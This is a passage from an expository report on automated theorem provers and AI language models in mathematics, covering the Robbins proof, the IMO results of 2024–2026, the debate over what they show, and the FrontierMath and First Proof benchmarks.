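The best-known success came from Otter's sister program, EQP, which William McCune wrote at Argonne. The question was about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. Two of them state that neither order nor bracketing matters in a sum. The third is

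n(n(*x*) + *y*) + n(n(*x*) + n(*y*)) = *x*,

where + can be read as "or" and n as "not". Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*.

Robbins's equation holds in ordinary logic. The two terms inside the outer n mean "neither *x* nor *y*" and "neither *x* nor not-*y*". One or the other is true exactly when *x* is false, so negating the whole gives *x* back. The open question was the converse, whether every system that obeys Robbins's three equations is a Boolean algebra.

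Robbins and Huntington found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to many students and colleagues. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, it is not hard to show that every finite system of this kind is Boolean. Any counterexample would therefore have had to be infinite, so a computer could not have found one by checking small cases.

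Steve Winker took up the problem in 1979. Wos suggested looking for extra conditions that would force a Robbins system to be Boolean. The Argonne provers easily confirmed several such conditions, and in 1982 Winker proved by hand that a very weak one was enough. The system only has to contain elements *c* and *d* for which n(*c* + *d*) = n(*c*). A program then only had to show that such a pair exists, a much smaller goal than deriving Huntington's equation for all *x* and *y*.

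EQP has the rules about order and bracketing built in, so it does not waste time deriving rearrangements of the same sum. But two expressions can then match in an enormous number of ways. McCune had the program try only the simplest matches. In some cases this cut the number of deductions from millions to tens, but it could also have blocked every route to a proof. In 1996 he ran searches with different combinations of settings, including limits on equation length and rules for choosing which equation to use next.

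EQP assumed Robbins's equation and that no pair of the kind Winker needed exists, then searched for a contradiction. The proof came after fourteen searches, each lasting several days and together totaling about five weeks of processor time. The successful search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory and finished on 10 October 1996 (McCune 1996, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*). In later searches EQP derived Huntington's equation directly, without Winker's result.

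The proof was only fifteen lines, so people could check it by hand. McCune also used it to guide Otter to a more detailed version, which a short, simple program then verified. Beeson treats the result as fulfilling the 1957 forecast, about thirty years late. The theorem's importance is less clear. The Argonne group knew of a few theoretical applications and no practical ones, and mathematicians who studied the proof learned little about why the theorem is true.

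### Proofs that work through a finite list

Computers also helped to settle questions by working through more cases than people could. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that if the theorem were false, the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of 1,476 particular arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map.

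Beeson does not count this towards the 1957 forecast, because mathematicians had found the argument and the computer only did the checking. Many mathematicians wondered whether a proof no person could check in full was a proof, and the journal's editors asked for a second, independently written program. The theorem was later checked completely in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. According to He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, most working mathematicians regarded efforts of this kind as "somebody else's business".

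The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem needed much less human reduction. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is impossible. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

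There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, too many to try one by one. Heule, Kullmann and Marek therefore wrote the problem as a formula of the propositional calculus, in which each number has a letter that is true for red and false for blue. For each Pythagorean triple, the formula requires that the three letters are neither all true nor all false. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to satisfy such a formula, fixes the colours of a few numbers, works out which other colours must follow, and abandons those choices if they lead to a contradiction. Davis describes an early version of this procedure, which he published with George Logemann and Donald Loveland in 1962.

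The three researchers split the problem into about a million parts, using rules they had tuned for it, and ran them for two days on 800 processor cores. The full proof was about 200 terabytes, and a separate program verified it. The proof does not show why the limit is 7,825.

This method could have settled Graham's question only if no colouring of all the whole numbers existed. If one did exist, the solver would have found a colouring for every finite stretch it tried without ever settling the question. EQP had a similar limit in the Robbins search, since it could prove the conjecture but not refute it. In both cases the researchers had to choose which answer to pursue before they knew which was right.

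### Did scores on standard problems predict these results?

From the 1990s, the field had an equivalent of contest results. Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner released the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) in 1993. Since 1996, an annual competition, CASC, has run provers on problems from the library, with a few minutes per problem and no human help.

These scores could not have helped anyone forecast the Robbins proof, since the first CASC took place only a few months before it. CASC rewards provers that are fast and need no supervision, which is only part of what it takes to settle an open question. For the Robbins proof, EQP needed days of computing, settings that McCune had adjusted over many searches, and a lemma that Winker had proved by hand.

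Later competition winners such as E and Vampire have a different use inside proof assistants, according to Jiang and colleagues. One tool for the proof assistant Isabelle picks out relevant facts, passes them to such provers and tries to rebuild the proof they find. Competition scores are a reasonable guide to how well provers do this work, because it consists of short problems that a program has to solve quickly without help.

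Known problems still helped in preparing for open ones. McCune compared several of EQP's strategies on a set of 33 test problems, and the Robbins searches used strategies of the same kind. The test problems had the same form as the open question, which was whether one equation follows from others.

Provers that had answered open questions in that form still failed on textbook theorems outside it. Beeson cites a master's thesis that went through about 150 exercises on rings in an algebra textbook. Only 14 could easily be stated in terms of a few axioms about the elements of a ring, and Otter could prove all 14. The rest involved whole numbers, or sets of elements and functions between them. Lagrange's theorem, one of the first results in a course on groups, says that the number of elements in a subgroup divides the number in the whole group. It has a short proof, but as of 2003 no prover had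 found one, because the proof combines elements, subgroups, functions and counting.

In 1996 a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, which Tarski had failed to prove. Seven years later, computers still could not prove a theorem that students learn in their first algebra course. A forecaster in 1996 who judged provers by their command of undergraduate mathematics would have said they were nowhere near solving open problems, while one who looked only at the Robbins proof might have expected them to master undergraduate mathematics quickly. Beeson estimated in 2003 that the remaining obstacles would occupy researchers for at least a generation.

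Whether a computer could settle a problem depended more on the problem's form than on how hard people found it. Nearly all the open questions that computers settled in these sixty years could be written as a few axioms or as a finite, if enormous, list of cases. Most open problems cannot be written in either form, so even a prover that solved every problem that can be would have settled only a very small share of open mathematics.

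The wait after the Logic Theorist was ten years if SAM's equation counts as a success, and forty if the first success was the Robbins proof. The length of the gap after the 2025 Olympiad also depends on what counts as success.

### How provers differ from language models

Liu describes the older programs as more or less brute-force searches that did not propose new ideas and only computed faster than people. This description fits the four-colour program, but it fits EQP less well. The New York Times wrote that people would have called EQP's proof creative if a human had thought of it, and Tarski and others had failed to find a proof. But EQP's rules were fixed, and McCune had made any judgements about which kinds of step were worth trying.

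A language model gets that judgement from training. It can work on problems stated in ordinary English, use definitions from any branch of mathematics, and was trained on a large part of the published literature. EQP had only one equation and one assumption to work with, apart from the rules for sums. Contamination therefore cannot explain its success, but EQP also could not use methods from other fields the way a language model can.

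Provers were also more reliable than language models. Each step of a resolution proof follows from earlier ones by a valid rule, so the program does not "prove" a false statement unless it has a bug. Language models do produce proofs of false statements, as the *BrokenMath* results showed, so their proofs need a separate check. Many recent systems combine the two approaches. In an early example, GPT-f, a language model suggested steps and a conventional program checked the finished proof. The maintainers of the Metamath library accepted 23 shorter proofs of known theorems that came from its suggestions, according to Jiang and colleagues.

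Finally, provers improved when someone invented a strategy or when computers got faster, and a strategy for equations did not help prove a theorem about subgroups. Training a language model, by contrast, can improve its work in many subjects at once, so the forty-year wait is a poor guide to how fast language models will progress. The mismatch between provers' results on textbook theorems and on open questions is a better precedent, because a language model may also find some open problems easier than their reputation suggests and some routine ones harder.

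## Olympiad results and the argument from them

AI companies have tested both formal provers and language models on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best AI score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and to the maximum of 42 in 2026. After the 2025 contest, researchers disagreed about whether systems that did this well on it would soon do research.

### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 two programs together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging objects. Their 28 points were one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

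The programs worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some problems, though they solved one within minutes. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A second language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for a Lean proof or disproof of each one, and every proof that Lean accepted became training material for harder problems. When an Olympiad problem asked for an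 answer, AlphaProof generated candidates and tried to prove or disprove each. It also kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that it generated, until it could solve the originals.

Unlike EQP, AlphaProof learned from its own successes which steps were worth trying. It practised disproving statements as well as proving them, so it did not need a problem setter to guarantee that a claim was true.

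AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a conventional program that works out the consequences of a diagram. Problem 4 asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. The system added a point that formed a right angle with two existing points, creating the pairs of similar triangles the proof needed. It finished 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

### Gold in 2025

The language models that reached gold level in 2025 worked in ordinary prose, and no program checked their steps. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model read the official problem statements and solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. It explored several approaches at once and combined them before answering. Google DeepMind had trained it by reinforcement learning on theorem-proving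 data and given it a selection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on Olympiad questions. IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students' and confirmed that they were complete and correct, but did not examine the system that produced them.

According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI did not enter the contest but ran an experimental model on the same problems under the contestants' time limits, without internet access or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs. The model solved the same five problems and offered no answer to the sixth.

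Both systems scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, which 67 of the 630 contestants won. Losing one point would have meant silver. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected to OpenAI's result on the grounds that the official marking guideline is not public and nobody could claim a medal without it. OpenAI published its proofs, however, so other mathematicians could look for gaps.

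Publicly available models did much worse. Of those that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31.5 per cent. Some companies also entered systems that write proofs in Lean. Harmonic's system solved five problems and ByteDance's solved four, but both took days.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced the first perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had a fixed time to submit solutions. Xiaohongshu said that nobody intervened during its test and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. Seven human contestants also scored a perfect 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve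 flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of three related models.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the same problems without tools, asking for four independent solutions to each. A panel of three AI models judged the solutions against a marking scheme and counted a solution as correct only if all three agreed. The panel accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores from four more models in his own tests.

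Problems 3 and 6, the hardest at the 2026 IMO, were difficult even for medallists. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) reports that one British contestant scored 42, but the other five, all medallists, earned a total of one point on Problem 3 and four on Problem 6. The cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points.

| Year | System | Score | Gold line | Conditions | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
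| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Problems translated by hand; up to three days | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Prose; contest time limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35 | 35 | Prose; contest time limit; no tools | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Fixed time limit; no human help | IMO organisers |
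| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 29 | Prose; no tools | Three AI models, then human experts |

Reaching a gold-medal score also became cheap. The software company Cline reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) that a DeepSeek model passed the gold threshold using 12 cents' worth of computing. Weaker models fell short of gold in the same test. GLM 5.2 scored 21, and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median contestant.

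In the earlier model, *f* is the chance of solving a problem that is within reach. On Olympiad problems, *f* had come close to 1, so the contest could no longer show which of the leading systems was best or whether they were still improving.

### The argument of July 2025

Much of the debate about what these scores mean for research dates from the weeks after the 2025 contest. Noam Brown, one of the three people behind OpenAI's result, wrote that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. One expert thought AI was less than a year from being used on unsolved research problems, according to *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

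Together, the optimists' remarks form an argument with four premises: the Olympiad problems were new to the models, so recall cannot explain the solutions; solving them takes invention; this ability is general, not specific to contests; and research problems differ from contest problems mainly in how long they take. The optimists conclude that models that can think for longer will solve research problems too. This conclusion depends on all four premises, and critics disputed each of them.

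### Whether the problems were new

The claim that the problems were new is the best supported of the four. The IMO accepts only new problems, and companies ran their models within days of the 2025 exams, so the solutions could not have been in the training data.

A new problem can still be closely related to existing mathematics. Setters choose problems that a teenager is unlikely to have met, but a language model is trained on far more text than any teenager has read. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave the example of Problem 3 at the 2025 US Olympiad, which is related to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic. Several models recognised the connection, but this was not enough to solve the problem. The solutions and hints that Google DeepMind supplied raise a similar doubt.

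Both points have good replies. The DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without the Olympiad material or hints earned the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. Epoch AI read the 2025 proofs and found that on most of the problems the models used the same approach as human solvers, which makes an obscure shortcut unlikely.

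### Whether they needed invention

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, wrote that Olympiad problems demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking" compared with earlier tests. Epoch AI disputed this for the problems the models had solved.

Before the contest, Epoch AI had named three things that make the hardest Olympiad problems hard: abstraction (finding general truths about the subject), creativity (having ideas that go beyond known techniques) and depth (taking many steps). AlphaProof's best result in 2024, its solution to Problem 6, had shown that a system could sometimes do without the first two. Only five contestants solved that problem, which is about functions with a certain property. People solve it by proving general facts about such functions, for example that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case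 proof, which resembles none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers. Epoch AI thought most mathematicians would expect this approach to fail on most interesting problems.

After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals were little evidence of new ability, because the problems were unusual. The five problems that the models solved had difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15 from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. The sixth problem, Matilda's tiles, was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the contest had no problem in the range that would have revealed a modest improvement.

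Problem 3, rated 25, was the hardest one the models solved. It asks how large *f*(*n*) can be compared with *n* if *f* is a function on the positive whole numbers and *f*(*a*) divides *b* to the power *a* minus *f*(*b*) to the power *f*(*a*) for every *a* and *b*. An obvious first move is to try simple values. Setting both *a* and *b* equal to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n* to the power *n*. Trying primes next leads to the rest of the proof and to the answer that *f*(*n*) is never more than 4*n*. The models' proofs followed this path.

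Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the models more trouble. In it, *n* lines must cover a triangle of points with *n* points along each side, and contestants must find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the three sides. The boundary of the triangle contains 3*n* − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of them. If *n* is at least 4, then *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* boundary points, which is too few, so one line must run along a side. Removing that line and the points on it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3. Chen's solution makes the reduction in one sentence, but the Google and OpenAI models each needed paragraphs of algebra. No publicly available model solved the problem on MathArena. Epoch AI attributes the models' difficulty to a lack of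 spatial intuition, which they have to work around.

Epoch AI credited the new models with reliability. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, although no program could check them. Reliability matters more for research than the label "incremental" suggests, because one wrong lemma can ruin a long proof. The gap between the public models and the experimental ones may have been largely due to how much computation they used. Epoch AI noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on MathArena when it could write 32 solutions and choose among them, and that a UCLA professor had reported that it reached the full gold score with better prompting and no further training.

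Epoch AI considered the 2025 selection of problems bad luck, so the results left open whether the models were creative. The perfect scores of 2026 showed that AI systems can solve the hardest problems on an Olympiad paper, but they do not by themselves show how, since AlphaProof had already earned full marks on a very hard problem by grinding.

### Whether the skill is general

Google DeepMind's 2024 programs could only do mathematics. The 2025 systems were general language models, and Brown contrasted OpenAI's with earlier Go and poker programs, each of which researchers had spent years building for one game. In Scientific American's interview *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu said that their team's methods for grading work without a single right answer would be useful beyond mathematics. If so, they should also be useful for mathematics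 outside contests.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, was not persuaded by the Olympiad results. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she wrote that when she asked chatbots about research mathematics, their arguments tended to be right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of current research. Every model made the same mistake about idempotents, operations that have the same effect when applied twice as when applied once. The models assumed that a theory that holds for ordinary categories also holds for infinite-dimensional ones, which experts know is false.

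Unlike the Olympiad scores, this is direct evidence about research ability. But it comes from one person's questions in one field, and Riehl could ask only the models publicly available at the time, which scored far below the experimental ones on the Olympiad. Riehl's remedy was to have a proof assistant such as Lean check the proofs. That would catch the error about idempotents, but it would not help a model find the right argument.

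Riehl also quoted Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". But Epoch AI notes that at least a third of Fields medallists had won IMO medals. Both can be true, because a gold medallist may have the talent for research and still need years to learn the subject. Language models have already been trained on much of the literature, so Buzzard's experience is a poor guide to how long they would need.

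Other objections concerned the fairness of the test. Riehl pointed out that models often produce several solutions and submit the best, which is like letting a team of students confer. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, listed ways a team leader could raise students' scores without solving anything for them. The leader could give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, choose the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody succeeded. Tao concluded that nobody should compare AI scores with each other, or with students' scores, unless the testers had fixed the method in advance.

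*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of these advantages, and that AI can also run many attempts in parallel outside a contest. For predicting research, the reply is right about extra time and parallel attempts, since a mathematician working on an open problem has no time limit and can consult many colleagues. But withdrawing failed attempts leaves a record of only successes, which overstates *f* on open problems as well as in contests.

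### The ladder of solving times

Wei based his case for further progress on how long people take to solve a problem. He ranked four tests by how long top human solvers take on each question.

| Test | Type of question | Human time per question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | Harder problems with short answers | About 1 minute |
| AIME | US contest, 15 questions with whole-number answers | About 10 minutes |
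| IMO | Six problems requiring proofs | About 100 minutes |

Each step is ten times as long as the one before. In the *Scientific American* interview, Wei said that the team had still been thinking about grade-school problems a year and a half to two years earlier. Three steps in that time works out to six to eight months per step.

Wei's list stopped at the Olympiad. The next steps would be 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, then 10,000 minutes, about a working month, and 100,000 minutes, roughly a working year. At the same pace, AI would be solving problems that take an expert a month sometime between July and November 2026, and problems that take a year in the first half of 2027.

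The mathematician Daniel Litt compared the same times but drew a more cautious conclusion. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduces, Litt noted that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed possible obstacles: keeping track of a long argument, planning far ahead, staying consistent, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." But he added that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

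OpenAI's team had partial answers. Brown wrote that the model thought for hours, while OpenAI's first reasoning model had thought for seconds, and that there was plenty of room to go further. Hsu said the extra thinking time had produced surprising gains. Some of the published proofs were five to ten pages long without a mistake, which is relevant to consistency. AlphaProof had shown that Lean can supply a clear reward for any statement that somebody has translated into Lean.

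Litt also asked whether the models had submitted wrong answers to Problem 6, because mathematicians have to spend time checking every false proof. Wei replied that OpenAI's model had recognised that it had no correct solution, which is encouraging but covers only one problem. Hsu said that the new methods were not in GPT-5, so GPT-5's false proofs in *BrokenMath* are not evidence for or against Wei's reply.

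Human solving time is a rough measure of how difficult a problem is for AI. All six problems from the 2025 Olympiad are in the same solving-time category, yet the models solved five and made no progress on the sixth. On MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 but not Problem 1, which people find much easier.

Open problems also have no solving time until somebody solves them, and every test on the ladder consists of problems with known answers, for which *r*, the share within reach, is close to 1. Longer thinking can raise *f* and bring more open problems within reach, but the ladder doesn't measure how many it could bring. The ladder gives much better support for predicting that AI will solve some open problems soon than for predicting which ones.

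### What each side would have expected next

Someone who accepted the whole argument in July 2025 would have expected AI to solve open problems by the summer of 2026, starting with those that an expert could finish in days and moving up to those that take months. They would also have expected general language models to solve these problems, and longer thinking to keep improving results. If contest scores had risen for a year while AI solved no open problems, that would have been strong evidence against the argument.

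Epoch AI was looking for a different sign, a hard problem solved with an idea that people would recognise as creative. Before the contest, it put the chance that a language model would produce such a solution, or solve Problem 3 or 6, at 5 per cent. A model did solve Problem 3, but that year's Problem 3 was easy. On Epoch AI's reasoning, medals won through long calculation or case analysis are weak evidence of future success in research. AI might solve open problems that yield to those methods, but would get stuck on those that need a new concept.

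Litt gave no date. His list of obstacles implies that AI should do worse as problems get longer, and that it should prove short, self-contained results well before it solves anything that takes a mathematician years. A proof of a famous conjecture soon after the contest would have surprised him, though his caveat allowed for it.

Riehl's experience suggested that AI would produce many fluent research arguments with hidden errors, and that its results would deserve trust only after a proof assistant had checked them. A correct AI proof in Lean would be consistent with this prediction, while a long AI proof in prose that specialists read and found sound would be evidence against it.

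These expectations overlap, since everyone in the debate could have accepted AI solving a few minor open problems with known methods in 2026. A long proof of a major conjecture, built on an idea that specialists had not had, would have distinguished between their views.

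## Research-level problems with known answers

Some problems are about as hard as research problems, but a mathematician has already solved them without publishing the solution. These problems fall between contest problems and open ones, and two projects test AI systems on them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath requires an exact answer that a program can check, and First Proof requires a complete proof, which mathematicians referee.

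### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when the leading models scored so well on older tests such as GSM8K and MATH that those tests barely distinguished between them. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the new problems, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The original 300 problems came in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly as hard as difficult undergraduate and Olympiad problems, though it allows more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that doctoral students meet early on.

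In July 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder problems to FrontierMath as Tier 4. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small research project in their own field and then condensing the result into one question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

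All but twelve of the problems are private. To answer one, a model writes a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A program runs the function and awards one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. The model can run its own calculations first, within a limit of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The problem writers try to choose answers that nobody could guess, such as a twenty-digit number rather than "yes" or "2".

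The drawback is that nobody grades the reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that a correct final answer can come from memory, pattern-matching or a shortcut. For example, a solver could compute the first few cases, spot a pattern and extend it to the case in question without proving that the pattern continues. Something similar happened with Tier 4. Models had solved three of its problems by the time it launched, but they relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified.

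The format also limits the subject matter. A statement about all even numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has no numerical answer to check, so a problem writer who has proved a general theorem must ask for an exact quantity that follows from it.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The leading models scored below 2 per cent on FrontierMath when it launched. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, each with two scores, one of 10 per cent or less and the other of at least 25 per cent. Someone at Epoch AI, quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said Epoch's own score for o3-mini was 11 per cent and guessed that the higher figures came from some mixture of extra computing power, tools and majority voting over many attempts. By September 2025 GPT-5 had the best average, just under 25 per cent.

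The table gives scores on Tier 4. Version 1 is the original set of problems, and version 2 is a corrected set that Epoch AI released in June 2026.

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | 1 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 1 |
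| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems (31 per cent), including four that no model had solved before. The previous best score was 19 per cent. Several mathematicians reviewed its solutions, and their comments were mostly positive, though some found the explanations imprecise.

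These systems did not all have the same budget. Google's AI co-mathematician, which runs many model calls on one problem, had no limit on calls or tokens. Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers never saw them, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

Scores rose fastest for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent a few months later. 量子位 reports 90.2 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of one problem among the 41 private problems in version 2.

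GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. In September 2026 it also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved by at least one model. Fourteen months earlier, Epoch AI had suggested that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

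Models sometimes solved problems without doing the work the setter intended. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath, since the problems are private and researchers look things up too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended argument, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Search also made a difference on the easier tiers. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of repeated runs, ChatGPT Agent, the only system with a search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had.

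### Errors in the problems

While testing its models, OpenAI found more mistakes in FrontierMath than it had expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians reviewed one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released version 2, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent.

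A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. FrontierMath's setters believed they held the answers, but 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in version 1 needed correcting or removing, so a perfect solver would not have scored 100 per cent. If all 19 had wrong recorded answers, a perfect solver could have expected to score about 62 per cent, and the AI co-mathematician's 48 per cent was over three-quarters of that. Some of the errors may have been harmless slips in wording, so the maximum was probably higher. Either way, part of the rise from 48 per cent in May to 88 per cent in the summer came from the corrections.

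The errors matter much less for the early results, because the models of 2024 could solve very few of these problems either way. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 172 needed no change. A model that solved six of the 300, or 2 per cent, would have scored 3.5 per cent on those 172 alone if all six were among them.

A review that relies on AI models to find errors may also miss some. A model that makes the same mistake as the setter is unlikely to flag the problem, and a later model that repeats the mistake earns a point for it. The mathematicians could only have caught these cases by checking problems the models had not flagged.

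### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. As of GPT-5.4's release, it had access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest. The arrangement became public only after OpenAI announced its o3 score, and the two organisations then said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025).

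If OpenAI's models benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems that OpenAI could see. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. On Tier 4, the model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had shown a similar pattern on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

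The comparison is weaker for Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI had the statements of every problem there and could have practised on them without solutions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is better evidence, because Epoch AI gave access only to OpenAI and Fable 5 still scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Access may have given OpenAI an advantage in competing for the top score, but it cannot explain why AI became able to solve most of these problems in 2026.

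### The first round of First Proof

First Proof tests written proofs, which FrontierMath does not grade. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had already answered each of the first ten questions with a proof of no more than five pages that had never appeared online. They published the questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the team posted its solutions on 13 February 2026.

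The organisers did not officially score the submissions or check how much people had helped, and left participants to discuss correctness in an online forum. Several submissions seem to have come from week-long dialogues between people and models. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. A success rate calculated from such submissions would reflect the people's contributions as well as the model's. The organisers treated the round as a trial for a stricter one.

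### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They collected ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One expert refereed each proof. The contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project and not to show the problems to any AI system that would keep the data. They also wrote down in advance how hard they thought each problem was.

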